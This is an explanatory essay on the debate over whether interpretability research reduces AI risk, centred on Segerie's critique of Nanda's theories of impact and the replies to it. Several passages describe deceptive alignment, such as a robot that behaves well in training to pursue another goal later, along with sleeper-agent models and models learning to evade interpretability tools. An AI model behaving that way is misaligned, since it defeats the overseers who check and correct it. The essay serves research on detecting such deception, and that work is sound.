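# The Case That Most Theories of Impact for Interpretability Fail, and the Replies to It

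## What is interpretability, and how was it meant to make AI safer?

Interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal workings. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, builds these explanations up from the network's small components. Many people in the field hope that interpretability will lower the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI, and they have proposed many ways it might. In August 2023 the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued against nearly all of them in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, and researchers have debated it since.

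### Weights, activations and features

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) gives the example of a network that tells cats from dogs. It takes a colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, which amounts to 30,000 numbers, and turns those into a 0 or a 1. Most of the adjustable numbers are weights, each of which sets how strongly one part of the network affects another. Training changes the weights little by little to reduce a measure of error on a set of examples. Nobody chooses their final values by hand, and they stay fixed once training ends.

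Activations are the numbers that the network computes on the way from input to output. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and usually applies a simple rule to the sum. A common rule, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. A layer of a thousand neurons produces a list of a thousand activations, which changes with every input even though the weights stay the same.

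Anyone who runs a model can print out all of these numbers, but they are hard to understand. In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that an ordinary program does something because a programmer wrote in that behaviour, but that someone who looks inside a language model finds huge tables of numbers that somehow produce its behaviour. He quotes Chris Olah, a founder of mechanistic interpretability, as saying that such systems "are grown more than they are built".

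Interpretability researchers try to describe the numbers in terms of features. Roughly, a feature is a property of the input, or of the model's computation, that the activations represent. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) lists "past tense", "character names" and "sentiment" as examples. An exact definition has proved hard to find. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but that makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans understand, but that would exclude a chemical regularity that a network predicting protein structure might have picked up and no human has noticed yet. The third, which they admitted was slightly circular, defines a feature as whatever a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to.

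They were more confident that a feature is usually a direction in the space of activations. The best-known evidence comes from older systems that turned each word into a list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen".

### Three features in two neurons

Neurons in language models rarely stand for just one feature, which makes them harder to interpret. Most are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than the layer has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

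*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case small enough to check by hand. A layer has two neurons, A and B, so its activations can be plotted as a point on a plane. The layer has to represent three features, say "the text is in French", "the text is in the past tense" and "the text mentions a dog". Each feature gets an arrow of length 1, with 120° between any two arrows. French is (1, 0), past tense is (−0.5, 0.87) and dog is (−0.5, −0.87). When several features are present, the network adds their arrows.

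| Features present | Neuron A | Neuron B | Readout for French, past tense, dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| French | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Past tense | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Dog | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Past tense and dog | −1 | 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose an analyst looks only at neuron B. It rises for text in the past tense, so she labels it a past-tense detector. She then looks at a past-tense sentence about a dog. The dog arrow cancels the past-tense arrow on neuron B, so B reads zero and she wrongly concludes that the sentence is not in the past tense. Neuron A would not help her either, because it reads −0.5 both for a past-tense text and for a text about a dog.

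The last column shows what she gets if she knows the three directions. She measures how far the activations point along each direction, by multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results, and sets negative values to zero. For a French text the values are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so setting the negatives to zero leaves the right reading. The method always works when only one feature is present. When two are present, it finds both but halves their strength. When all three are present, the directions cancel out, so no method could distinguish this text from one with none of the features.

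Overlapping features interfere with each other only when they occur together. If each feature is rare, or "sparse", this seldom happens, and the network gains more from storing extra features than it loses to interference. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions. When the features were often present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Wider layers have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The team wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize" to real networks.

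Neurons that respond to several features do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features are at right angles to each other but rotated 45° from the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. The analyst can then separate the features just by rotating the axes back.

### Finding features and using them

In a trained model, unlike the toy case, nobody knows the directions in advance. The main tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Its training penalises poor reconstruction and the use of many entries at once. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) explains that the second penalty rests on the hypothesis that a sparse enough description will separate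 naturally into concepts a person can recognise. Given enough pairs of readings from neurons A and B, an SAE should ideally recover the three arrows, but not their names. Someone, or another AI system, must then read the texts that activate each entry and guess what it stands for. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in one mid-sized commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and thinks that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts.

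A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out one identifiable computation. In Amodei's example, a model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with a "capital" feature activates "Austin".

Probes are simpler. A researcher who wants to know whether a model represents French collects activations from French and non-French texts and trains a basic classifier to separate them. She has to think of the property beforehand and supply examples of it. A probe can also miss a feature that is present, as Shi and colleagues show with two features that point in opposite directions along a single line. A purely linear readout recovers at most half of each feature's variation, however rare the features are, while a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of it once they are rare enough. Even a successful probe doesn't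 show that the model uses the information. Shi and colleagues propose a scale of claims from "the information is present" up to "this explains the computation". A successful probe supports only a claim near the bottom, and the higher claims need an experiment that changes the feature and measures the effect on behaviour.

Researchers disagree on whether a probe counts as interpretability. *Impact stories for model internals*, a September 2023 post, avoids the word "interpretability" in its title because it suggests that a human understands what the internals mean, which some uses of internals do not require.

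One way to run the experiment is steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's activations while it runs. Anthropic did something similar with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the resulting "Golden Gate Claude" brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

### Deceptive alignment

None of this needs a safety motive. That motive came largely from a worry that Evan Hubinger and colleagues set out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They asked whether a trained model that itself pursues an objective would pursue the one its designers had trained it for. The model's behaviour may not reveal which objective it has. If pressing a button is the only way to turn on a lamp, a model that aims to press the button and a model that aims to light the lamp will act identically throughout training.

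That could happen by accident, or through deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well because developers are training or watching it, while it pursues another goal. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a small grid. Its designers want it to reach corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B. There are two rounds of training, then three of deployment. If the robot goes to B in training, the training process rewrites it to seek A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training rounds, it keeps its objective and can reach B in all three deployment rounds, so behaving well in training serves that objective better.

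They proposed that this requires three conditions. The model must have an objective that extends beyond the next update to its weights, be able to work out that a selection process is acting on it and roughly what that process selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end. Joe Carlsmith observes in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that "alignment" in the term appears to mean alignment with the training objective, which may itself be a poor match for what humans want.

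Black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, would be unreliable for detecting such a model, because its strategy is to pass the tests. Amodei compares them to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him, where you may learn something from how he answers but would not want to rely on it. Examining the model's internals looked like a way round this problem. Training rewards and punishes a model's outputs but gives it no direct feedback on how it represents its thoughts, so a model might learn to produce faultless answers without learning to hide the computation behind them. Hubinger and colleagues had already warned that, when models are selected on their internals, whoever inspects them may have to be better at finding problems than the model is at hiding them.

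### Nanda's longlist

A theory of impact states the steps by which a line of research would reduce risk from AI. The hope that it would help to look inside a model, for example, might be spelled out in four steps: researchers learn to recognise deceptive planning in activations, a company checks its new model before release, the check gives the right answer, and the company acts on it. One can then doubt each step separately. *Impact stories for model internals* suggests asking of any such theory how much human understanding it needs, how complete that understanding has to be, and whether a method that ignores internals would be enough. The second question separates plans that otherwise look alike, because a rough tool may be enough to find one dangerous capability in a model, but showing that there are none takes extreme thoroughness.

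The best-known collection of these theories is by Neel Nanda, then an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. Nanda (2022) posted *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* on the AI Alignment Forum on March 11, 2022, and Segerie's critique begins with it. Nanda said he was listing 19 arguments he had heard, though the list now has 20. He called them "pretty scattered and early stage thoughts", warned that some overlapped, and later said he had spent one to three hours on the post. Several of the ideas go back to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger's 2019 write-up of Olah's thinking. The entries sort fairly well into five families.

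The first is auditing, which means inspecting a model and releasing it only if the inspection turns up nothing alarming. Olah's team, then at OpenAI, practised with a game. One researcher secretly tampers with an image classifier, for instance by making it label pictures containing both a dog and a cat as "rifle", and a colleague has to work out the change from the model's internals, without looking at its errors. Nanda lists auditing for deception separately, as a lower bar than a full audit. He thought it might be feasible even if researchers could examine only scattered parts of a model, and so might still work if interpretability turned out harder than he hoped. His list also includes auditing a model partway through training and training AI systems to interpret more powerful ones.

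Some theories go further and propose using interpretability to improve training. Human feedback ordinarily rewards right answers, but if raters could see the model's internals, they could reward right answers reached for the right reasons, much as a teacher asks pupils to show their working. The most ambitious proposal makes an interpretability tool's output part of the quantity that training minimises. The tool would have to be too good for the model to game or at least, in Nanda's more modest version, hard enough to game that training tends to produce honest models instead.

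Nanda and the people he discussed the list with disagreed over these two families. He favoured auditing a finished model and doubted that a tool would stay reliable if models were trained against it. He wrote that if aliens were reading his mind, he would have no idea how to think deceptive thoughts that their instruments missed. Others favoured using a tool during training. They argued that a model that knows about the scan might learn habits that deceive without any deceptive thought at the time, so an audit would come too late. A tool used during training might catch a clumsy deceiver before it became a skilled one.

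A third family aims at predicting and understanding AI systems in general. Nanda's example is the induction head, a component of language models that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Researchers found that induction heads form abruptly during training, a sign that models can gain abilities suddenly. Nanda hoped for more regularities like this that could be extrapolated to future systems. This family also includes the search for real instances of theorised dangers, such as deceptive alignment, and the broad claim that interpretability speeds up all other alignment research by showing why a model goes wrong. The entry on whether anyone needs a theory of impact for understanding black boxes roughly fits here too.

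Interpretability was also meant to help with coordination and regulation. If rival developers could examine each other's models, they would have more reason to trust one another and less reason to race. Regulators could base rules on inspections that work, and a documented case of a model that only seemed aligned might persuade a sceptical industry to slow down.

The last family is about extracting knowledge. In Olah's "microscope AI", people train a model on a lot of data, study what it has learned, and act on that knowledge themselves, so that no one has to deploy an AI agent. Hubinger says Olah likes to explain the idea by contrasting Google Translate, which gives you translations, with an imagined interface to all the linguistic knowledge inside it. Olah thought agents would probably outcompete microscopes. The twentieth entry, which Nanda credits to Tao Lin, belongs here because it also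 aims to extract what a model knows. It would use the length of the shortest explanation of a model's behaviour as a training signal, to get the model to report what it knows rather than what a human would expect to hear.

Nanda also had a small discussion group score the theories out of ten. The ranking covers only the first 19, which suggests the twentieth was added later. Speeding up other alignment research came first, followed by auditing for deception and then auditing in general, which was the most controversial of the highly rated theories. Microscope AI came seventeenth, regulation eighteenth, and trust between developers last. Nanda called the scores "very off-the-cuff hot takes" and said nobody should expect the participants to stand by them.

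## What did the 2023 critique claim, and what did its author later revise?

Segerie published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* on August 17, 2023. He opens by recalling that, after he gave a talk on AI risk and then a presentation on interpretability, someone asked him what the point of doing this was. He had taught interpretability, and says he had steered too many people into it. The post began as a critique of Nanda's longlist and grew to cover other plans for interpretability, including a few that he says nobody supports. It concerns deep learning models like GPT and excludes work on explaining small models.

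He warns at the start that he "erred on the side of making claims that were too strong", preferring to let readers dispute precise points rather than hedge every statement. A single case where a strategy works would therefore refute his claim that it is "doomed from the start", but not the milder view behind that claim. He says he was most confident that interpretability was nowhere near able to audit a model for deception, that a list of a model's features could not show it to be safe, and that other safety work had better theories of impact.

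### Three stated objections, and infeasibility

The broadest objection in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* is that people could probably get whatever they want from interpretability more easily without it. If DeepMind announced that it had discovered deception in a GPT model, Segerie would expect the discovery to have come from ordinary prompting. He makes a similar point about induction heads. Researchers could already see that models suddenly gain the ability linked to these components, because they measured the models' errors throughout training and tested whether they could copy a random series of words. Looking inside the models only showed that the components appeared at the same time. Segerie also organised two hackathons on models that rely on misleading correlations in their data, and strongly encouraged participants to use interpretability. Nobody did,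 though he admits this is weak evidence.

He also objects that the field pursues too many aims at once, and gives Nanda's list as an example. He thinks it is very hard to optimise for several objectives together, so anyone who wants, say, rival developers to cooperate should work on that directly. This seems the weakest of his objections, because better microscopes helped both medicine and metallurgy without having to be designed around both. It is still true that a side benefit matters little if a dedicated effort would achieve more, but that is the objection about better alternatives, applied to each use in turn.

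His remaining main objection is that success in interpretability could be harmful, mostly because the same insights could make AI systems more powerful. He adds that interpretability gives people a false sense of control. For example, after spending five hours on induction heads, he felt that he understood much more, but he was no closer to any guarantee.

Most of Segerie's detailed sections raise doubts about feasibility, though he does not list infeasibility among his three main disagreements. He says that auditing for deception is "out of reach", and he asks what a finished explanation of a large model would look like. He thinks it would take more than human intelligence to produce readable code that reproduced GPT-4's abilities. Such code would also be dangerous, because people could optimise it and perhaps make it improve itself. A chart showing that the model can code and hack would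 be safer, but he doubts that anyone would learn more from it than from an ordinary test of those abilities.

Segerie treats microscope AI in much the same way. If the new fact you hope to learn by examining a model is already on the internet, a search will find it. If nobody knows it yet, finding it may take experiments or active thought, so the model has to act as an agent, which microscope AI was supposed to avoid. The fact could also be a deep pattern in the training data that the model picked up and people missed. Segerie thought that reading such a pattern off the weights would be too hard, and that a model able to find it without exploring would probably be beyond the level of the mathematician Ramanujan and perhaps too dangerous. He calls this reasoning "fuzzy", and the part about hidden patterns is the least convincing, because a narrow scientific model might pick one up without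 being exceptionally capable at anything else.

Dmitry Vaintrob, who has worked on the theory of superposition, read the critique as mostly about feasibility. In *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* he condenses it into three general reasons for doubt:

- A model has enough room in its weights to hide deception from any tool.
- Explaining every part of a model would cost too much.
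- Progress has been too slow to track complex behaviour before AI becomes very powerful.

Vaintrob accepts that undetectable deception is possible in principle, but doubts that ordinary training produces it. To the objection that interpretability takes too many resources, he replies that deception is a high-level behaviour, so someone might be able to check for it without understanding each neuron, much as an engineer can judge whether a bridge is stable without modelling its crystals. He takes the worry about slow progress most seriously, and thinks AGI will very likely arrive before even messy tools for tracking deception exist.

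He doesn't consider any of his hopeful stories more than 50% likely, and offers them only to show that some fundamental interpretability research is worth doing. Segerie accepts that too, writing in his conclusion that there should probably be a "non-zero amount of researchers" in the field. They disagree much more about how promising the work is than about whether anyone should do it.

### Verdicts on Nanda's 20 theories

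In an appendix to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie answers Nanda's list entry by entry. Most of his comments give one of four verdicts: the theory is out of reach, is not the most direct way to the goal, is "dual use" (it would also help capabilities research), or is valid only if other theories succeed.

| No. | Theory | Verdict | Segerie's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
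| 1 | Speeding up other alignment research | Valid only if others succeed; dual use | He rejects almost all the others |
| 2 | Predicting future systems | Not the most direct way | Interpretability mostly explains phenomena after people find them |
| 3 | Auditing | Not the most direct way | Auditors already test behaviour |
| 4 | Auditing for deception | Out of reach | The tools are nowhere near good enough |
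| 5 | Trust between developers | Not the most direct way | Governance and outreach do more |
| 6 | Finding real cases of theorised dangers | Not the most direct way | Other methods can expose deception, and by then it may be too late |
| 7 | Better human feedback | Not the most direct way | Training on each step of reasoning may work better |
| 8 | Checking alignment at each stage when AI systems help to train stronger ones | An improvement, but not enough | Human raters would still prefer models that act as agents |
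| 9 | Putting a tool's output in the training objective | Dual use | Models would also learn to evade the tool |
| 10 | Norms for developers | Not the most direct way | Behavioural evaluations can support norms now |
| 11 | Regulation | Not the most direct way | As for 10 |
| 12 | A culture of understanding failures | Not the most direct way | Outreach, standards and benchmarks are more direct |
| 13 | Making ignorance about models obvious | Not the most direct way | Fascination with interpretability may draw people into capabilities work |
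| 14 | "Do we even need a theory of impact?" | Dual use | Money and people are limited |
| 15 | Microscope AI | Out of reach | Learning new facts from weights is too hard |
| 16 | Training AI to interpret stronger AI | Too speculative | AI at that level would already be dangerous |
| 17 | Forecasting sudden jumps | Not the most direct way | Mostly as for 2 |
| 18 | Catching misalignment during training | Out of reach | Mostly as for 4 |
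| 19 | Auditing partway through training | Out of reach | Mostly as for 4 |
| 20 | Short explanations as a training signal | Dual use; out of reach | As for 9, 15 and 16 |

For half the list, Segerie's objection is that interpretability is "not the most direct way" to the goal, not that the theory is wrong. An audit that used interpretability could still be good, but Segerie argues that behavioural tests would produce results sooner. A breakthrough that made deception audits feasible would therefore overturn the verdicts on entries 4, 18 and 19, which rest on one argument, but it would do little for the other ten unless interpretability also beat the rival methods.

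Segerie supports some of these comparisons much better than others. On norms for developers, he cites a survey that presented experts with 50 statements about what AI companies should do, none of which mentioned interpretability. On trust between developers, he only asserts that the public statement on AI risk achieved more coordination than interpretability probably ever will.

### What he spared

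Segerie's best theory of impact "so far" was outreach. Interpretability is an engaging way into AI research, and he used it in his own classes. He also liked findings that surprise people. One was the odd string "SolidGoldMagikarp", which showed that a model could produce unexpected results. Another was that a model trained on Othello moves had formed an internal representation of the board, which he thought helped show sceptics that language models do more than repeat patterns. But outreach gives little reason to do new research, since Segerie already had enough material for ten hours of classes and saw no need for more.

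He was more favorable to retargeting a model's goals, which means finding where a model represents its goal and replacing it with a better one. He called this "a promising quest" because it wouldn't require reverse engineering the whole model. He pointed to work on a network that solves mazes, but doubted that the technique would be reliable against deception. He asked whether subtracting a deceptive model's activations on a sad prompt from its activations on a joyous one, then steering with the difference, would just produce a joyous deceptive model.

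Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, was considering doing more interpretability work when he read *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He was open to being dissuaded, but commented that the post mostly hadn't changed his mind. His plan resembled retargeting, which he thought Segerie had "barely" criticised. He also thought that much of the post amounted to a complaint that existing work was unimpressive, and replied that researchers could do better work.

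Segerie was "kind of excited about" only one end point, latent adversarial training. In ordinary adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. Realistic inputs are hard to construct, so the latent version disturbs the model's activations instead. Segerie still worried that developers would have to find the right settings by trial and error, which is risky when the model might already be deceptive. Another worry was that a model that stays well behaved under small disturbances might still become deceptive under conditions outside that range.

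### The objections as a formula

Segerie gives no formula, but his objections fit together in one:

**value = chance of success × (benefit − benefit of the best alternative) − harm**

"Benefit" is how much a working interpretability tool would reduce risk, and "the best alternative" is whatever else would do the same job. Only the difference between the two counts, because people can use the alternative whether or not interpretability works. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

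| Case | Chance of success | Benefit | Best alternative | Harm | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An enthusiast's estimate | 50% | 100 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| Interpretability is infeasible | 5% | 100 | 20 | 5 | −1 |
| Other methods are nearly as good | 50% | 100 | 90 | 5 | 0 |
| It has too many aims | 50% | 100 | 80 | 5 | 5 |
| It is harmful | 50% | 100 | 20 | 45 | −5 |
| Milder versions of all of these | 25% | 100 | 60 | 10 | 0 |

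The objection about too many aims is that adding up interpretability's benefits across several uses can exaggerate its advantage over other methods. Suppose the benefit of 100 comes from four uses worth 25 each. The enthusiast compares the whole 100 with a rival method that scores 20 on one of those uses. If each use has its own method that scores 20, the rivals together score 80, and interpretability adds much less than it seemed to.

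In the last row, changing only the chance of success or only the alternative would leave a value of 15, and changing only the harm would leave 30. Making all three changes brings the value to zero. So Segerie could have overstated every objection, as he says he was prepared to do, and still be right that the field was attracting too many people. But if most of the objections are slightly weaker still, the value becomes clearly positive.

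If another method does the job as well as interpretability, interpretability adds nothing, however likely it is to succeed. Better interpretability tools would then help only once they outperformed that method.

The formula leaves out opportunity costs. A researcher who spends a year on interpretability can't spend that year on something else, whether or not the project succeeds. Segerie thought these costs could be "huge", especially for researchers at the big AI companies. But the alternatives he favoured were mostly in governance and outreach, and he acknowledged that a version of his argument applies to alignment research in general.

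### Infeasible and harmful at once?

Segerie claims that nobody can understand models well enough to oversee them, but also that understanding them could make them more powerful. These claims may seem to conflict.

He answers in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that partial understanding helps capabilities sooner than it helps oversight. Developers can easily measure whether a change makes a model faster or cheaper to run, but they have no clear measure of safety. As an invented example, suppose that understanding 20% of a model is enough to speed it up, but reliable oversight takes 90%. If the field stalls at 40%, it will have sped up AI without making anyone safer. The formula subtracts the full harm even when the chance of success is low. A false sense of control requires even less understanding, because people can overestimate tools that don't work at all.

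So the two objections are compatible, but only if partial understanding does little for safety. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who also commented on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, held a similar view. He said mechanistic interpretability "probably has to succeed very ambitiously to be useful", but made an exception for higher-level methods that don't build up from small components. Some safety tasks also have a clear measure, such as the auditing game that Olah's team played, where anyone can count how often the player finds the hidden change. Partial understanding might be useful early for tasks like that.

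Segerie also had little evidence that interpretability was already helping capabilities. He said work on induction heads had led to better model designs. He also pointed to a paper on making models run faster, whose method was very similar to the "logit lens", a way of reading a model's provisional next word from its middle layers. But the paper did not cite the logit lens, so the similarity doesn't show that interpretability research caused the gain. In a footnote, he quotes Peter Barnett, who had seen only two papers in which interpretability improved language models, both from the same lab.

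### What he later revised

Segerie's post appeared on the forum LessWrong, where users look back at older posts in an annual review. It came 26th in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, and users had written 6,264 posts that year. Around the turn of 2025, Segerie reviewed *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* himself in a long comment on the post. He was "still very happy" to have written it, "even if some of the claims are now incorrect", and he graded the claims by how likely he now thought he had been right.

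| Probability that he was right | Claims from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Over 90% | Interpretability predicts future systems poorly; reverse engineering has no clear way forward; too many junior researchers choose the field; coordination matters more |
| 70–90% | A full list of features would have no clear safety use; microscope AI is unpromising; latent adversarial training is promising; outreach is the best theory of impact; models will reason in readable English; interpretability gives a false sense of control |
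| 30–70% | Other methods are probably better; deception audits are out of reach; the field has too many aims; listing all features is infeasible; automating the research is harmful; steering adds little to prompting; interpretability already helps capabilities |
| 10–30% | Successful interpretability could be harmful by helping capabilities; interpretability assumes that the model is not working against its user |
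| Under 10% | The world is not coordinated enough for public research, and useful results would be too dangerous to publish |

He softened his claim that interpretability could be harmful more than any other. By then he thought that sparse autoencoders, even if they became useful, probably wouldn't boost capabilities much, and that it seemed easier to delete a model's abilities with interpretability than to add new ones. But he still wouldn't be very surprised if interpretability led to a new kind of AI that learned from much less data.

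He also became more hopeful about feasibility because of two developments. The first was sparse autoencoders, which "genuinely surprised" him because friends had tried the general idea without apparent success. He now thought listing a model's features might be possible, but he still didn't see how to turn such a list into an argument that the model was safe. The second was representation engineering, which reads or changes a model's internal representations directly, for example with probes and steering. A simple probe had detected models that researchers had trained to hide bad behaviour, and it had worked on new cases better than he expected. He wanted to know whether it would also work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful. He admitted he had been overconfident in treating control through internal representations as just a new form of prompting.

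He later decided that calling deception auditing with interpretability "out of reach" was a little too strong. He said instead that auditing for deception was currently much simpler without interpretability, and pointed out that the first major demonstrations of deception in AI systems had come from studying behaviour. He also added an exception to his criticism of microscope AI, since researchers had extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to expert players. He expected general-purpose AI systems to make this unnecessary by teaching such concepts themselves.

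In terms of the formula, Segerie had lowered his estimate of the harm and raised his estimate of the chance of success, but he had hardly changed his view of the alternatives. He graded his claim about the alternatives as uncertain, yet wrote that it was still "basically right" and that he couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat more conventional methods on a realistic task. His review mentions a possible counterexample from a company called Sieve, which claimed that it could steer a model better with sparse autoencoders than with other techniques. In Sieve's task, the prompts often ran to more than 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model tended to ignore its instructions. Segerie found this interesting but suspected that it might still be a toy example.

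He said he should have been more charitable to the value of simply understanding models better, which he had been dismissing. The formula handles this benefit badly because there is no obvious rival method to compare it with, and nobody can say in advance what the understanding will be used for.

None of this changed his priorities. He thought AI companies had reduced risk far more by testing their models and publishing responsible scaling policies than by doing interpretability. In these policies, companies commit to safety measures as their models become more capable. He said the other work he had recommended in 2023, such as demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and technical work for regulators, had also reduced risk far more than interpretability. By then he had co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, and was confident that he was reducing risk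 more there than in his earlier work. He was less sure about the future, and wrote that interpretability might eventually outdo the methods he preferred.

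## Can a model be shown safe by understanding all its parts?

Enumerative safety is the plan of listing all of a model's features and checking that none is dangerous. It is attractive because testers can try only the situations they think of, whereas a complete list would include everything the model can represent, even if no test had revealed it. Segerie called this plan "doomed from the start", and few interpretability researchers have defended it against him.

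### Why a list of features might not be enough

Segerie's main reason, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, is that no feature is good or bad in itself. He imagines finding that one channel in the 53rd layer of an image model responds to guns. The model might be dangerous, or it might just be able to recognise a gun, and the feature would look the same either way. His later review similarly points out that a model can know about lies, or even be capable of lying, without ever telling one. A model that has learned from the internet will also have features for fraud and poison, which it needs to spot a scam or warn a parent about bleach, so rejecting every model with such features would rule out every useful model.

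She could also trace what each feature connects to. A gun feature that leads to a warning is less worrying than one that leads to a plan to buy a gun. Olah hopes to solve superposition and then make claims about a model's circuits, but Segerie answers that this is just enumerative safety "stated in terms of circuits rather than features". His answer seems too quick, because knowing what a feature does would settle many cases like the gun feature. His other main objection, that danger can come from the way harmless parts combine, would still stand.

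He compares features to atoms, since studying atoms reveals little about whether the molecule they form is dangerous. Situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, probably includes the date, its location and what its users need. None of this knowledge is alarming, and removing it would make the model worse at its job. Some of what combines to make a model dangerous may also lie outside the model. If a model looks up a recipe in a book and follows it, its weights may contain nothing about the dish.

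Segerie also doubted that anyone could make the list. The word "feature" has no agreed definition, and because of superposition, an inspector would have to consider sets of neurons rather than just individual ones. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 10³⁰¹ such sets. This objection had weakened somewhat by the time of his review, because sparse autoencoders (SAEs) make it unnecessary to search every set.

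He still thought any list of features from an SAE would have gaps. He wrote that SAEs reproduced only 65% of the variation in a model's activations, and that some features might be spread over several layers or be beyond human understanding. He also discussed "sleeper agents", models that researchers have trained to misbehave only when a certain trigger appears. He expected that an SAE trained on text without the trigger would find no deception feature in such a model.

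Even people who disagreed with Segerie about interpretability mostly agreed with him about enumerative safety. Demski accepted the criticism, at least of the version Segerie attacked. Vaintrob wrote in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* that understanding AI systems completely, down to the neurons, is "neither likely nor desirable". In the written dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), Nanda said he felt "fairly pessimistic" about enumerative safety. He thought researchers would have to explain something like 99.9% of a model before anyone could be confident it was safe.

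### Two attempts at reverse engineering

Reverse engineering a network means trying to recover the algorithm it runs, which would show how its parts combine. Segerie also doubted that this was feasible, and gave two examples of how hard it had been on small models.

The first example is the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Researchers traced this to a group of attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. Segerie thought that explaining the full circuit and the method would take a three-hour video. The circuit explains only why the model ranks "Mary" above "John", not why those two names are candidates in the first place. It also leaves some of the model's performance on this one word unexplained.

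His second example is a model with only two layers. Redwood Research studied its induction heads using a method called causal scrubbing. In this method, researchers write down a hypothesis about which parts of the model matter and what they do. They then replace the activations that should not matter under that hypothesis with activations from other inputs. If the model predicts the text as well as before, the hypothesis passes, and any drop in performance shows how much it missed. After refining their hypothesis four times, the Redwood researchers could restore 86% of the loss, a measure of how well the model predicts. They did not expect to reach hypotheses that were fully specific or that a human could fully understand.

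Induction heads were among the field's best-known discoveries, but describing them as continuing repeated patterns may capture only a small part of what they do. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* discusses replacing such a head with a few lines of code that only continue repeated patterns, and offers a guess that the code would recover 10–20% of what the head contributes. It raises a similar worry about a neuron that responds to French text. Models have several such neurons, which probably don't all do the same job, so the label "French" may leave out most of what makes each one useful.

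Nanda's best example of a fuller explanation was another head in GPT-2 small, which stops the model from repeating earlier words when it shouldn't. His students found that their account explained 77% of the head's effect on ordinary text, but only 30–40% once they also had to specify how the head selects which words to attend to. He was encouraged that, as far as he knew, they had found no examples in which the head was useful for anything else. His critics replied that 30–40% was not a complete explanation.

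### Greenblatt's bar

In a comment on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Greenblatt described what "very ambitious success" would look like. Researchers would split a model into parts, pick parts at random, and almost always be able to explain 90% of the optimisation that training had applied to each. They would then combine these explanations to understand the whole model well enough to answer questions such as whether it is deceptive. Random selection matters because researchers usually publish the parts they managed to explain. Greenblatt complained that even these hand-picked explanations typically performed worse than much smaller models.

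He uses "90% of the optimisation" to mean roughly that someone could use the explanation to build an AI that works as well as the original would have after 90% of its training. This is much stricter than it sounds, because each further improvement in a language model takes far more computing power than the last, so a small rise in loss can cancel the gains from most of the training.

The table shows this with invented numbers. The original model has a loss of 2, and a version with its internals wiped out has a loss of 10. Half of the original's loss comes from text that no model could predict, and the other half shrinks slowly, in proportion to training compute raised to the power −0.05. "Loss recovered" is the share of the gap between 10 and 2 that an explanation closes.

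| Training that the explanation is worth | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.000 | 100% |
| 90% | 2.005 | 99.9% |
| 10% | 2.122 | 98.5% |
| 1% | 2.259 | 96.8% |
| 0.1% | 2.413 | 94.8% |

Here, an explanation that recovers 95% of the loss corresponds to only about a thousandth of the training, even though it looks nearly complete. Greenblatt applied the same reasoning to a well-known study of neurons that detect curves in images. The study explained about half of the loss, which he thought probably corresponded to "well less than 10%" of the optimisation.

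In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the sceptics estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 covering less than 98% of its performance would perform only as well as GPT-3.5, though they noted that the numbers needed checking. Such an explanation might cover grammar and common phrases but leave out the abilities that make GPT-4 more dangerous than GPT-3.5.

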